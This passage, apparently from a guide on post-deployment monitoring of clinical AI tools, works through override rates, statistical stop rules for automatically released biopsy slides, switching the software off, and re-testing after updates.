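Algorithm-free cases can also mislead if the software has changed how clinicians work. At the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the software arrived. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% with the software and 22.4% without it. Comparing only the two later figures makes the software appear to add 2.9 percentage points, even though both are below the original rate. A hospital should therefore record clinicians' unaided performance before launch for later comparison.

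### Why overrides fall

*Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* found only four studies that reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. A change in this rate is hard to interpret. Suppose clinicians override 12% of recommendations at launch and 6% a year later:

| Per 1,000 recommendations | At launch | Advice has improved | Attention has lapsed |
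|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 70 | 28 | 35 |
| Right ones overridden | 50 | 32 | 25 |
| Override rate | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 30 | 12 | 65 |

The override rate is the same in the last two columns, but clinicians follow more than five times as many wrong recommendations when their attention has lapsed. To tell which has happened, reviewers can check a random sample of 100 accepted recommendations. They would expect to find about one error if the advice had improved and about seven if attention had lapsed. Measuring c and m again would also show whether clinicians have become easier to mislead.

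### A worked stop rule

A stop rule needs a numerical threshold that staff agree on before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, managers who have come to depend on the software can explain away each bad month. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for building formal statistical tests into monitoring.

Suppose a large laboratory releases 2,820 biopsy slides a month without a pathologist, and expects 20 of them to contain disease, as in the earlier example. Pathologists re-read a random 300 each month, which takes about 10 hours. They should find about 2.1 diseased slides. A common control limit for counts like this is:

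**limit = expected number + 3 × √expected number**

This gives 2.1 + 3 × 1.45, or about 6.4, so the laboratory stops automatic release if pathologists find seven or more. If nothing has changed, chance alone would trigger a stop less than once in ten years. A lower warning level of five could prompt pathologists to re-read another 300 slides within a week.

Suppose the share of diseased slides rises from 0.7% to 2%. Under the earlier assumptions about harm, a pathologist should read the slide once that share reaches 1.7%. The monthly sample has a 39% chance of reaching the limit, and a 78% chance of doing so at least once in three months. Re-reading 600 slides a month, with the limit recalculated as 11, would raise the monthly chance to about 65%.

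A monthly limit can miss a small but lasting rise. Six months with four diseased slides each would never trigger even a warning, but a total of 24 when 13 were expected would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. A cumulative-sum chart, which keeps a running total of the differences between observed and expected counts, is designed to catch such a rise. The Japanese centre used one to track its endoscopists.

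Some events should stop the software without any calculation, including:

- a serious injury that the software probably caused;
- an update that the supplier did not announce;
- two months in a row without the re-reading results.

The hospital doesn't always have to withdraw the algorithm entirely. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists recalibration, retraining and restriction as alternatives, depending on the risk. If nearly all the missed disease was on slides from one scanner, the laboratory could send that scanner's slides to pathologists and keep releasing the others.

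### Switching off and working without the software

In the survey Chang and colleagues analysed, 74% of hospitals said more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating their predictive AI. Sharing the evaluation can be useful, but the person named in the written arrangement should be able to stop the software at any hour without anyone else's approval. Restarting it can require wider agreement, since a wrong decision to restart is usually more dangerous than having people do the work for a few more days.

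The right to stop using the software means little if the hospital can't cope without it. In the biopsy example, stopping would add 95 hours a month to the pathologists' work. A laboratory that had cut its staff to match the savings would soon have a backlog, and its managers would be under pressure to ignore the limit. To avoid this, the laboratory could keep some staff hours spare or arrange for another laboratory to take the extra slides.

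Regular practice days with the software off would test this plan and give clinicians a chance to maintain their skills. But where the software helps, patients seen on those days would lose its benefit. If the difference found in Poland between colonoscopies with and without the software is real, every 100 practice colonoscopies would leave about three more patients with an undetected adenoma. Simulation avoids this risk to patients, though it may be a poorer test of how staff perform on a busy day.

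Stopping protects only future patients. If 2% of released slides were diseased, about 56 patients from the past month would have received a false "normal" report. The plan should therefore specify how far back pathologists will re-read slides and who will contact the patients.

### A fresh review after each update

An updated model needs new tests, even if the product keeps its name. It also needs new control limits, because the old limits depend on the old version's error rate. The contract should require notice of every update and let the hospital keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

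A sensible test starts with the fixed reference slides, then runs the new version in silent mode beside the old one. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the two on cases not used in development, with assessors who don't know which version produced each result. The hospital should set the criteria for accepting the new version, and for going back to the old one, before the comparison begins. Once someone has used the test cases to improve the software, those cases no longer provide an independent test, and the hospital needs new ones.

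The amount of testing can depend on the risk. A change to the wording of a report may need only a quick comparison and close monitoring, while a new model that releases slides by itself should go back to an earlier stage of human review. If an update can't wait, for instance because it fixes a security flaw, the laboratory can install it at once and have pathologists read every slide until the new version has passed its tests.
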